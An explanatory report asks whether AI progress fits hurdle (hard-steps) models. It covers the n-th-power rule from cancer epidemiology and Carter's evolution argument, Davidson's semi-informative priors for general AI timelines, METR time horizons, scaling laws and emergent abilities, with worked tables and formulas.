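# Do AI capability gains follow the slow start and steep rise predicted by models of sequential hurdles?

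## What is meant by hurdles, thresholds and power laws in AI progress?

Some outcomes can occur only after several unlikely events, or hurdles, have happened. Cancer is a well-studied case. A cell turns cancerous only after it has collected enough mutations, and each of those mutations is expected to take much longer than a human life to occur in any one cell. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, trace the mathematics to a 1953 model of cancer. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter introduced the same model in 1983 for the evolution of intelligent life. In both fields, the chance that all n hurdles have been passed rises as the n-th power of the elapsed time, so it stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

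The same reasoning might apply to AI. Suppose a useful automated researcher has to read papers, plan experiments, write code and notice its own errors, and is worth little if it can do only three of the four. Outside observers would see a flat line for years as AI cleared the first three hurdles, then a jump when it cleared the last. Whether AI progress follows this pattern is a separate question from whether hurdles cause it, because other things can also make progress speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that three of four capability measures sped up, which would fit a chain of hurdles but would fit a better training method equally well.

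In this report, a hurdle is anything that must happen before a capability or outcome can appear. In a sequential model, the hurdles must be cleared in a fixed order, while in a conjunctive model they must all be cleared, but in any order.

### Three levels

People who reason this way about AI place the hurdles at three different levels, and each level has its own clock.

At the research level, hurdles are the breakthroughs researchers need before anyone can build a given system. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson considers general AI, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. One of his illustrative lists of prerequisites includes good exploration, good hierarchical planning, good memory and sample-efficient learning (learning from few examples). He counts from 1956, when the field began, in calendar years, researcher-years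 or growth in the computing power used for the largest AI systems.

At the training level, the hurdles are skills that a single model acquires during training. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, trained simple neural networks on 500 versions of a small artificial puzzle. In each version, the network had to report whether a string of 100 ones and zeros had an odd or even number of ones at three particular positions. The positions differed between versions, and some versions came up far more often than others. The error on any one version stayed flat and then dropped, and the networks generally learned the more common versions first. At this level, progress is measured against the number of training updates, the number of examples or the size of the network.

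At the task level, the hurdles are the steps within one piece of work, each a single action or inference. An AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) might have to find a fault in a program, write a correction, run the tests and read the results. If every step has a 99% chance of going right, and one mistake ruins the job, the agent finishes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Success therefore falls as tasks get longer. At this level, a slow start and steep rise appear only if the task stays the same while the reliability of each step improves.

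The levels are easy to confuse, partly because progress at two of them is measured against computing power. This represents the whole field's effort at the research level, but only the amount used to train one model at the training level. A sudden drop in error on one of Michaud's puzzles is not evidence about how many breakthroughs researchers still need. Nor does an agent's trouble with long tasks imply that it lacks a skill, since it may have every skill the task needs but make mistakes too often.

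### Hard steps, hazard rates and independence

Only hard steps produce the slow start. These are hurdles whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, illustrates this with a die. Throwing two sixes in a row takes 42 throws on average, so it is hard for a player with 12 throws, who succeeds about 24% of the time, and easy for a player with 300, who almost never fails. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on the time available as well as on the hurdle. Carter also notes that the n-th-power rule holds whether or not the hard steps have to come in a fixed order, because the order changes only a constant factor.

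The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. For someone rolling a die until a six comes up, it is one in six per roll, however long they have been rolling. For a series of hurdles, the rate rises as hurdles are cleared. The chance of finishing within the next year is almost zero when six hard steps remain, and reaches the hazard rate of the last step when only one remains. At the task level, the event is the mistake that ends the attempt, and the rate is measured per unit of task length instead of time.

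Independence is the assumption that clearing one hurdle gives us no information about the chance or speed of clearing another. Under this assumption, the probabilities can be multiplied, so four hurdles that each have a 50% chance of being cleared within a decade have about a 6% chance of all being cleared in that time. If the four can only be cleared together, the chance is 50%. Davidson points out that, under independence, we can't infer from researchers solving two problems easily that a third will be easy too. He calls this "fairly unrealistic", but adds that the assumption has to hold only approximately, and only for two of the requirements, for a conjunctive model to be worth using. One reason to doubt independence in AI training is that a larger model or a better dataset may help with several hurdles at once.

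### How developers make a model, and how they measure it

The training pipeline is the series of stages that produces a model. Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. They next fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want, such as following instructions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Progress in pretraining is measured by the fall in loss, a measure of prediction error that is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token.

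Scale is the size of a training effort. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) breaks it into the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of data, and the amount of compute (the arithmetic that training uses).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. The scoring rule is often a program. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, pointed out in January 2026 that anything a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning. A model may therefore do better on gradable tasks than on the messier work they are meant to represent.

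METR's own yardstick is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure on METR's 228 software tasks. Several engineers attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (For 29% of the tasks there were no usable timings, so an expert's estimate stands in.) Each model then attempts each task several times and a program marks the results. In METR's original method, a logistic regression links the probability of success p to the task's length t:

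log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The number α is higher for a more capable model, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to one half makes the left side zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), which is about four minutes for GPT-4.

METR describes this number as the amount of serial human labour that the model can replace at a 50% success rate, so it does not measure how long the model can work by itself. The number is also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Finally, Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task for AI separately from the time it takes humans, and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes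 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

### Four shapes of growth

Several kinds of curve rise fast, and they can be very hard to tell apart over a limited range. Writers on AI tend to call them all exponential. The table shows four such curves in arbitrary units, chosen so that all reach about 100 at time 10.

| Elapsed time | Linear | Power law (sixth power) | Exponential (doubles every unit) | S-shaped |
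| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.006 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 60 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 50 |
| 8 | 80 | 26 | 25 | 95 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 200 | 6,400 | 102,400 | 100 |

Between times 6 and 10 the power law and the exponential nearly coincide, so it would be hard to tell them apart with noisy data from that stretch alone. But the power law starts far lower, and by time 20 the exponential is sixteen times as high.

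The difference is easier to see on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples. When only the vertical axis is logarithmic, exponential growth is a straight line. A power law gradually flattens on that chart because its doubling time keeps getting longer. For example, a sixth-power curve doubles whenever elapsed time grows by about 12%, which takes 0.6 units at time 5 and 2.4 units at time 20. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line with a slope equal to its exponent, and exponential growth bends upwards. A linear trend that starts from zero is also straight on that chart, with a slope of one. The S-shaped curve looks almost exactly exponential at first and then levels off, whatever the axes.

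The steep rise predicted by the hurdle model differs from a steady exponential because its proportional growth is fastest at the beginning, when the absolute numbers are too small to notice. The n-th-power rule holds only while the chance of completion is small. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the complete curve for a series of hurdles is S-shaped.

Readers of METR's chart already disagree over these distinctions. The time horizons it plots up to May 2026 appear to grow exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fits an S-shaped curve to METR data. Its hypothesis is that gains from larger models and more data had levelled off, while a separate burst of improvement in reasoning kept overall capability rising.

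### Two meanings of "power law"

A power law is any relation of the form y = c·xⁿ. The literature on AI progress uses the term for two largely unrelated things.

In the hurdle model, x is time, y is the probability that every hurdle has been cleared, and the exponent is the number of hard steps. Hanson and colleagues report that human cancers typically need six or seven hard mutations, and that estimates for the evolution of advanced life on Earth range from roughly three to nine hard steps. With six hard steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance of success by 64.

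In research on training, x is scale, y is loss, and the exponent is small and negative. Kaplan and colleagues found exponents of −0.076 for the number of parameters, −0.095 for the amount of data, and −0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. At that rate, halving the loss through parameters alone would take a model about 9,000 times as large. Later work generally adds a floor that the loss cannot go below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical fit rather than a universal theorem, with slopes that differ between experimental settings.

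The exponent of a loss curve does not show how many hurdles a capability involves. Michaud and colleagues derive a power-law loss curve from discrete skills. If the skill ranked k-th is used with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and a model learns the most-used skills first, then after n skills the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to n^−α. Here α reflects how quickly skills become rarer, not how many of them a capability needs. In the basic version of their theory, each prediction relies on at most one skill, so every new skill reduces the loss immediately. That is nearly the opposite of a model in which nothing works until everything is in place. Scaling laws may not require skills with power-law frequencies. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), small language-model-style networks learned to predict random walks on a random graph. The loss followed scaling laws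 even though neither the walks nor the graph contained a power law.

### Steep curves without thresholds

A threshold is a value of time, scale or skill below which performance is near zero and above which it rises quickly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea into wide use. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. One example is arithmetic, tested with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. This fivefold gap suggests that any threshold depends on the model family and how its developers trained it, rather than on arithmetic itself.

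A curve can look like this without containing a threshold. When the sixth-power column of the table is plotted up to time 10, the curve seems to take off at around 6, where it has reached about 5% of its final height. Plotted up to time 20, it seems to take off at around 12, again at about 5%. The apparent turning point moves with the edge of the chart because nothing special happens to the curve at either time.

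Scoring can create the same impression. If a benchmark gives credit only for an answer that is right in every digit, a model may improve long before its score moves. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this on six tasks with apparent jumps, where the loss was already improving in small models whose accuracy was no better than chance. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of measure may account for the suddenness altogether, but that cannot be true of every case. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes experiments by Gu and colleagues on models that learned facts from invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. Sharp transitions appeared as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose, and they remained when the researchers measured loss, which gives partial credit.

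Loss averaged over thousands of examples can also fall smoothly and hide jumps in performance on particular groups of examples. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues that found such jumps by splitting a language model's loss into groups.

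## Why do many sequential hurdles produce a slow start and a steep rise?

Suppose a project must clear n hurdles in a fixed order, and only luck decides how long each one takes. While the project is at hurdle i, its chance of clearing that hurdle per unit of time is a constant rate, λᵢ. A rate of 0.1 a year means an average wait of ten years.

For a single hurdle, the chance of having cleared it by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is nearly λt as long as λt is small. At 0.1 a year, the chance after one year is 9.5%, while λt gives 10%. For n hurdles in order, the corresponding approximation is

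P(t) ≈ λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λₙ · tⁿ / n!

If the project could work on every hurdle at once, its chance of finishing by time t would be the product of n small chances, λ₁t × λ₂t × … × λₙt. This product accounts for the rates and the n-th power of time. The n! (1 × 2 × … × n) comes from the fixed order. Five events can happen in 5! = 120 orders, all about equally likely while the rates are low, and a sequential project can finish through only one of them, so its chance is about 120 times smaller.

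The start is slow because n unlikely events all have to happen in a short time. Extra time improves the odds at every hurdle, and those improvements multiply, which makes the rise steep.

The hazard rate follows from the same reasoning. A project can finish in the next month only if it has already cleared n − 1 hurdles and now clears the last one. The chance that it has cleared the first n − 1 is λ₁ · … · λₙ₋₁ · tⁿ⁻¹ / (n − 1)!, and multiplying by the last rate gives

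h(t) ≈ λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λₙ · tⁿ⁻¹ / (n − 1)!

The exponent for the rate at which new cases appear is one lower than the exponent for the share of cases that have finished. This is easy to overlook when estimating the number of hurdles from data, since some data sets record the rate and others record the share.

### Five hurdles at 0.1 a year

When all the rates are equal, there is an exact formula to check the approximation against. For five hurdles it is

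P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) · [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + (λt)³/3! + (λt)⁴/4!]

The part after the minus sign is the chance that the project has cleared four hurdles or fewer. With λ = 0.1 a year, the results are:

| Year | Exact chance of having finished | Power-law approximation | Exact hazard rate, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.000008% | 0.000008% | 0.00004% |
| 5 | 0.017% | 0.026% | 0.016% |
| 10 | 0.37% | 0.83% | 0.15% |
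| 20 | 5.3% | 27% | 0.95% |
| 30 | 18% | 203% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 56% | 2,604% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 97% | 83,333% | 6.5% |

The approximation is already about 10% too high after 14 months, and by year 10 it is more than twice the true value. Around year 26 it passes 100%, when the true chance is 12%. By then, hurdles with an average wait of ten years no longer count as hard. The exact curve still starts slowly and rises steeply, but less steeply than the approximation predicts. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, its slope is 4.2 at year 10 and 3.4 at year 20, so using the slope to estimate the number of hurdles would give too low a count.

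Projects also make steady progress during the flat part of the curve. By year 10 the average project has cleared about one hurdle, and by year 20 about two, although only 5% have finished.

Like the sixth-power curve, this one has no threshold. The rates are the same in year 1 as in year 40, and the steep rise comes from the growing share of projects that have one hurdle left. The curve is steepest at year 40, when the chance of having finished is 37% and rising by about two percentage points a year, but it is nearly as steep for some years before and after.

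The rise is not exponential either, because its relative growth rate falls over time. Under the power law, the chance grows at a relative rate of n/t, where n is the number of hurdles and t is the time in years. With five hurdles, that rate falls from 50% a year at year 10 to 25% a year at year 20.

In the long run the hazard rate levels off, because nearly all the projects still running are stuck at a single hurdle. When the rates differ, that is the slowest hurdle, and it can determine the shape of the whole curve. Suppose four of the five hurdles take two years each on average and the fifth takes 50. About 57% of projects finish by year 50, almost the same as before, but 21% finish by year 20, four times as many as before. From then on the hazard rate stays close to 2% a year, so after a short delay the curve is that of a single hurdle. The steepness of the rise therefore depends on the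 number of hurdles of comparable difficulty, and a long list of prerequisites may contain only one or two that are slow enough to affect the curve much.

### A curve for many projects

Among 1,000 independent projects of the original kind, about 4 would have finished by year 10, 53 by year 20 and 560 by year 50. Each project stays unfinished until it clears its fifth hurdle, so no single project follows that curve. The model predicts the probability of an event, or how often the event has happened in a population, but not how well any one system performs.

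The n-th-power rule gives the probability that the last hurdle has been cleared, which charts of AI progress don't measure. A model that scores 40% on a benchmark does not have a 40% chance of having cleared its last hurdle, and a time horizon of two hours isn't a probability at all. Applying the rule to benchmark scores requires a further assumption. For instance, the benchmark might consist of many tasks, each requiring its own chain of hurdles to be cleared, and the score might count the completed chains. If the chains are similar in length and difficulty, the average score could then follow the n-th-power curve. Without an assumption of this kind, whether a score rises steeply or steadily is not evidence for or against sequential hurdles.

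### Hard steps come out evenly spaced

Suppose an event with an average wait of 1,000 years occurs within a particular decade. It is almost as likely to have occurred in the ninth year as in the first, because it has the same chance of occurring each year until it happens, and it was very unlikely to happen in the first eight years. The same is true if the average wait is a million years. A harder event is less likely to occur within the decade, but if it does occur, its difficulty has almost no effect on the timing.

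If n hard steps are all completed within a window of length T, their completion times are spread like n points dropped at random on a line of that length. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces with an average length of T/(n + 1), and the last piece is the time left after the final step. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) works out what this implies for the history of life.

In *Five Locks*, the blogger ak1089 tested the result by simulating 200 million attempts to pick five locks within half an hour. The fifth lock would normally take ten times as long as the fourth. Only 162,767 attempts succeeded, and in those the locks took an average of about 5, 49, 372, 457 and 460 seconds. The two easy locks took their usual time. The two hardest took almost the same time as each other, and the average time left over was also about the same, at 458 seconds.

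The result does not require a constant hazard rate. According to *New Hard Steps Results*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, the statistician David Aldous extended it to any step whose chance of success at first grows roughly in proportion to time, and to histories that can branch along different paths.

The spacing is even only on average, and a single history can be very uneven. With five hard steps, each piece averages 17% of the window, with a standard deviation of 14%. Even spacing also requires a deadline. Without one, a hurdle that is ten times as hard takes ten times as long.

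### Cancer and age

C. O. Nordling, who developed the 1953 model of cancer, pooled deaths from all cancers among men in Britain, France, Norway and the United States. He found that the death rate rose as the sixth power of age between 25 and 74. A death rate is a hazard rate, so an exponent of six points to seven hurdles, and Nordling proposed that a cell becomes cancerous after seven successive mutations.

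In *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, Armitage and Doll (1954) analysed 17 types of cancer separately because pooling them could have hidden differences. They used deaths in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951, and counted cancers of the same organ in men and women as two types. On logarithmic axes, the lines for cancers of the oesophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas were nearly straight, with slopes between 4.97 and 6.48. Armitage and Doll took this as consistent with six or seven changes in the cell. They assumed only that the changes were distinct, stable and in a fixed order, not that they were mutations.

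Other cancers, including those of the lung, breast, prostate and cervix, departed from the line. Armitage and Doll argued that such departures are expected when exposure to a cause changes over a lifetime. In a chain of seven changes, a burst of exposure that speeds up the first has the most effect in youth, when there is still time for the other six, while one that speeds up the sixth has the most effect in middle age, when many cells have already undergone five. Falling exposure to a cause of a late change could therefore explain why breast cancer deaths rose more slowly than the sixth power of age at older ages.

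An unmeasured rate that can vary freely will explain almost any curve, so this is weak support unless other evidence confirms it. Such evidence exists for lung cancer, where deaths at old ages fell short of the sixth-power line, but the shortfall disappeared in comparisons of people born in the same five-year period, who had grown up with similar smoking habits.

Penile cancer allowed a more direct test. If the first change can happen only in the presence of a foreskin, later circumcision should give less protection. Armitage and Doll calculated that men circumcised between the ages of 6 and 16 would have 77% of the risk of uncircumcised men, and the figure from clinical records was 67%. For men circumcised between 17 and 35, the calculated figure was 98% and the clinical figure was 96%. But the number of patients was small, and Armitage and Doll attributed the close agreement largely to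 coincidence.

Armitage and Doll were just as careful about the number seven, because fewer stages would give the same slope if one of the rates rose with age. Coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcer also became more common with age in a similar way, and Armitage and Doll found it hard to believe that all these diseases shared one mechanism. Three years later, *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution* (Armitage and Doll, 1957) proposed a model with only two stages, one of several rival models that fit much the same data.

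Cancer suits the model because the population of cells is enormous. *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* gives a formula in which the hazard rate is proportional to the number of stem cells at risk and to each mutation rate. Hanson and colleagues estimate that the human body has about 30 trillion cells and that about 40% of people develop cancer. If every cell ran the same independent risk, each would have a lifetime chance of roughly one in 60 trillion of becoming cancerous. Cancer is therefore common among people even though any given cell is extremely unlikely to pass all the hurdles.

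### The evolution of intelligent life

Carter had only one planet to work with, so he argued from timing instead. In 1983 he pointed out that intelligent life took nearly 5 billion years to appear on Earth, about half of the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion. Evolution has no obvious connection to the burning of hydrogen in stars, so we would not expect the two times to be so close.

Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence normally takes to evolve. If it takes much less time than a star lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it takes about as long as a star lasts, the match is a coincidence, which he thought unlikely. If it takes far longer, most planets never produce intelligence. On the few that do, all the hard steps must fit into the star's lifetime, and the last probably comes late. Intelligent observers would always find themselves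 on one of those few planets. Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare.

The even-spacing result gives an estimate of the number of steps. The last of n hard steps arrives, on average, a fraction n/(n + 1) of the way through the available time. An arrival at the halfway point implies one step, and Carter originally proposed one or two. Later climate studies suggested that the ageing Sun will make Earth too hot in only about another billion years, so about five-sixths of the time has passed. In 2007 Carter raised his estimate to five steps, or six if life began on Mars.

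Such estimates are rough. Watson (2008) gave a best guess of about four steps. Hanson and colleagues calculated 3.9 from the 1.1 billion years that remain for complex life, and 12.5 from the 0.4 billion that passed before life appeared. The dates also give no upper limit on how hard the steps were. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, showed that as the assumed average waits grow towards infinity, the likelihood of the observed dates approaches a constant above zero. A step that takes 100 billion years on average therefore fits the fossil record about as well as one that takes 100 trillion. For the same reason, life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that its origin was easy.

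Hanson and colleagues extended the model from single planets to the whole universe. They found that the n-th-power form still holds under several complications. A fixed delay only shortens the time available, and a step that can be tried just once only multiplies the result by a constant. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing advanced life. Most such life should therefore appear late, on long-lived planets. By their calculation, more than 99% of it would appear after today, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable beyond 50 billion years.

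The proposed explanation for why we are here so early is that some civilizations expand quickly and prevent others from arising in the space they take over, which sets a deadline for civilizations like ours to appear. This explanation assumes the power law and does not test it. If the steps in Earth's history were not hard, our early arrival would be much less puzzling, and the case for this explanation would be much weaker.

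### Were the steps in evolution hard?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues doubt that the steps leading to intelligent life were improbable. They examine five popular candidates for improbable steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), multicellular animals, and humans. The main reason for thinking these improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but an event can look unique without being unlikely. The first lineage to succeed may take all the available room, or change the environment so that no other lineage can repeat its success. Later lineages may also have made the same step and died out without a trace.

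One living example is *Paulinella chromatophora*, an amoeba whose ancestors took in a photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the much older event that led to plants. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably still think the older event was the only one of its kind.

If the steps were fairly easy, something else must have delayed them, and Mills and colleagues think it was the environment. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago, so the hazard rate for the last step was effectively zero for the first 91% of Earth's history. Eukaryotes and animals also needed oxygen, so low oxygen would have held up three of the five candidate steps. This contradicts the assumption that each step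 has a constant rate once the previous one is complete. It also means the steps are not independent, because one change in the atmosphere affects the odds of several. An outcome held up by low oxygen would appear soon after oxygen rose, without the n-th-power rise that the hard-steps model predicts. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted that model, and their alternative also requires the build-up of oxygen to have been likely, which remains uncertain.

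Hanson replied to the preprint in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that any one of the transitions may have been waiting for the right conditions. But he finds it hard to explain without hard steps why the intervals between transitions are similar to one another and to the time Earth has left. He also thinks the apparent emptiness of the universe requires a very improbable step somewhere.

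The even spacing of the candidate steps supports the hard-steps model less than it seems to. Mills and colleagues accept that the candidates are spread out fairly evenly, with intervals of 0.5 to 1.4 billion years. But five points placed at random would leave four intervals within a factor of three of one another only about one time in ten, so the record is, if anything, more regular than hard steps would usually make it. One likely reason is that people choose the candidates partly for their spacing. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) lists good spacing among the things to look for in a candidate. If researchers select events that way, the spacing provides little independent evidence for the model.

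Watson defends the model but concedes a good deal to the critics. He adds periods after some steps during which the next one cannot happen, such as the time that oxygen took to build up after photosynthesis began. If these periods add up to Δ and the habitable lifetime is T, the last step arrives on average at

(nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

If T is 5.7 billion years and humans arrived 80% of the way through, the original model gives four hard steps. Adding a delay of 1.5 billion years reduces this to between two and three. One of them is the emergence of humans, and Watson's preferred candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and eukaryotes. The number of hard steps depends on how much delay one assumes, because the dates alone don't show how much of the time was spent waiting for unlikely events rather than for suitable conditions.

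Other planets could provide better evidence. Oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life should be very rare if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, but common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if Mills and colleagues are right. Oxygen can also build up without life, so Watson recommends looking for it together with a gas such as methane. The two do not last long in the same atmosphere unless something keeps replacing them.

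## What follows if general AI requires a series of breakthroughs?

Davidson's 2021 report is the fullest application of hurdle models to AI research. It estimates the chance that general AI arrives by the end of 2036. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much time, labour and computing power the field has used, and that nobody has built general AI yet. This person has never seen a chatbot or a benchmark score and has no opinion about how much of the work is done. Davidson intends this person's estimate as a starting point, which other evidence can raise or lower.

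### One hurdle of unknown difficulty

In the simplest version, every calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and each failure is a reason to lower the estimate of that chance. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for this, puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(N + 2) after N failures and no successes. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the rule works badly at the start. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of general AI within a year and 91% within ten.

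Davidson replaces the 50% with a probability of success on the first trial that he bases on how often people have achieved comparably ambitious things, such as building transformative technologies or proving famous conjectures. He favours values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. Another setting controls how fast failures lower the estimate. At his usual setting, an initial chance of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 after 100 failures. At a setting that gives failures less weight, it would fall only to 1 in 110.

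With his central figure, the chance of success in the next year after N years without success is 1/(300 + N). This chance fell from 0.33% in 1956 to 0.27% in 2021. Given no success before 2021, the chance of success by the end of 2036 is 4.2%. Starting from 1956, the chance of success within the first N years is N/(N + 299), or about 25% for the first century.

In this model, the yearly chance of success is highest in the first year, so there is no slow start. The chance then falls because each failure suggests that the problem is harder than it looked. Taken literally, the model makes 1956 the most likely year for the invention of general AI. Davidson considers this unrealistic, and adding hurdles fixes it. His more basic reason for adding them is that general AI seems to require strong abilities in many different areas, or several separate breakthroughs.

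### More than one hurdle

In Davidson's conjunctive model, the hurdles are independent and each has its own unknown yearly chance of being cleared, so their probabilities multiply. Adding hurdles would normally make general AI less likely, so Davidson raises each hurdle's first-trial probability until every version gives the same 25% chance of general AI in the first century. The number of hurdles then changes only the shape of the curve. Each hurdle needs a first-trial probability of about 1 in 101 when there are two hurdles and about 42% when there are 100.

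The chance that general AI arrives in a particular year, if it has not arrived before, then works out as follows:

| Year of research | 1 hurdle | 2 hurdles | 100 hurdles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.01% | practically zero |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.15% | 0.0002% |
| 25 | 0.31% | 0.26% | 0.09% |
| 50 | 0.29% | 0.33% | 0.37% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.46% |
| 200 | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.35% |

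With several hurdles, the yearly chance of reaching general AI starts very low, rises for decades and then slowly falls. It rises because it becomes more likely that only one hurdle is left, and it falls because a hurdle that remains after a century is probably very hard. If the rate of clearing each hurdle were known and fixed, the chance would level off instead. Davidson found that the versions with several hurdles overtake the single-hurdle version after 25 to 50 years, even with 1,000 hurdles.

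If there are a hundred hurdles and each has a 42% chance of being cleared in the first year, researchers clear most of them quickly, and on average only about two are left after 65 years. At that point, the probability of having cleared them all rises roughly as the square of time (a slope of about two on logarithmic axes), rather than as the hundredth power, because most of the hurdles are not hard.

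Davidson also simulated a sequential model, which has no convenient formula. In it, researchers must clear the hurdles in order, at most one a year. The pattern is the same but stronger. With ten hurdles, the yearly chance stays low for longer and overtakes the single-hurdle version after about 50 years. He would not endorse a chain so long that it ruled out success by 2020, since nobody in 1956 had grounds for that much confidence.

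### Why the forecast hardly moves

Extra hurdles make surprisingly little difference to the probability of general AI by 2036. The table shows Davidson's probabilities, all conditional on no general AI by the end of 2020. Each column starts from a different first-trial probability in the single-hurdle version.

| Number of hurdles | 1 in 50 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
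| 1 | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

In most columns, adding hurdles raises the probability because the total for the first century is fixed. The hurdles shift probability from the early decades to later ones, and the years from 2021 to 2036 are late enough to gain from this. Davidson defends fixing the total by arguing that his 1 in 300 already allows for general AI needing several different things. Someone who had not allowed for that would have to lower the total first.

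The choice of period also affects the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000, 100 hurdles, and the total fixed over the first 500 years, the chance by 2036 drops from 1.5% to about 0.1%. Davidson mentions this as a way to get a very low forecast, and thinks it reasonable to give the view some weight but not to be confident in it.

The change is also small because the calculation uses no information about how many hurdles remain. In the two-hurdle version with the central inputs, there is a 57% chance that one hurdle was left at the end of 2020 and a 43% chance that both were. The chance of general AI by 2036 is 8.9% if one was left and 0.8% if both were. The 5.4% in the table is the weighted average of these two forecasts. Learning how many hurdles remain would change the forecast far more than learning that there were two to begin with, but Davidson set out to avoid that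 kind of judgement.

In 2021, after combining several versions of the model, he put the chance of general AI by 2036 at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. More recently, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

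### Counting effort instead of years

AI research involved far more people and computers in 2020 than in 1956, so calendar years may be the wrong unit for counting trials. Davidson therefore repeated the single-hurdle calculation twice, defining a trial first as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years and then as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. Both inputs were growing fast, so each year contained many trials, about ten at the 11% annual growth he assumed for researchers.

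The clock also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose each researcher-year has the same small chance of clearing a hurdle, whenever it takes place. The n-th-power rule then applies to cumulative effort, E, instead of time:

P ≈ c · Eⁿ

If yearly effort grows exponentially at a rate g, cumulative effort is proportional to e^(gt) − 1. After a few doublings the 1 no longer matters, and

P ≈ C · e^(ngt)

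In calendar time, the early probability grows exponentially, n times as fast as effort does. If effort doubles every two years and there are four hard hurdles, the probability doubles every six months. A chance of one in a million would become one in a thousand after five years and about 6% three years after that, though the approximation would fail soon afterwards.

The number of hurdles is difficult to infer from dates alone. Four hurdles with effort doubling every two years produce the same curve as two hurdles with effort doubling every year, because the curve depends only on the product of the number of hurdles (n) and the growth rate of effort (g). Telling these cases apart would also require a measure of effort. Exponential growth over time is therefore not an argument against hurdles. If effort stopped growing, the exponential growth would stop too, even though the hurdles had not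 changed.

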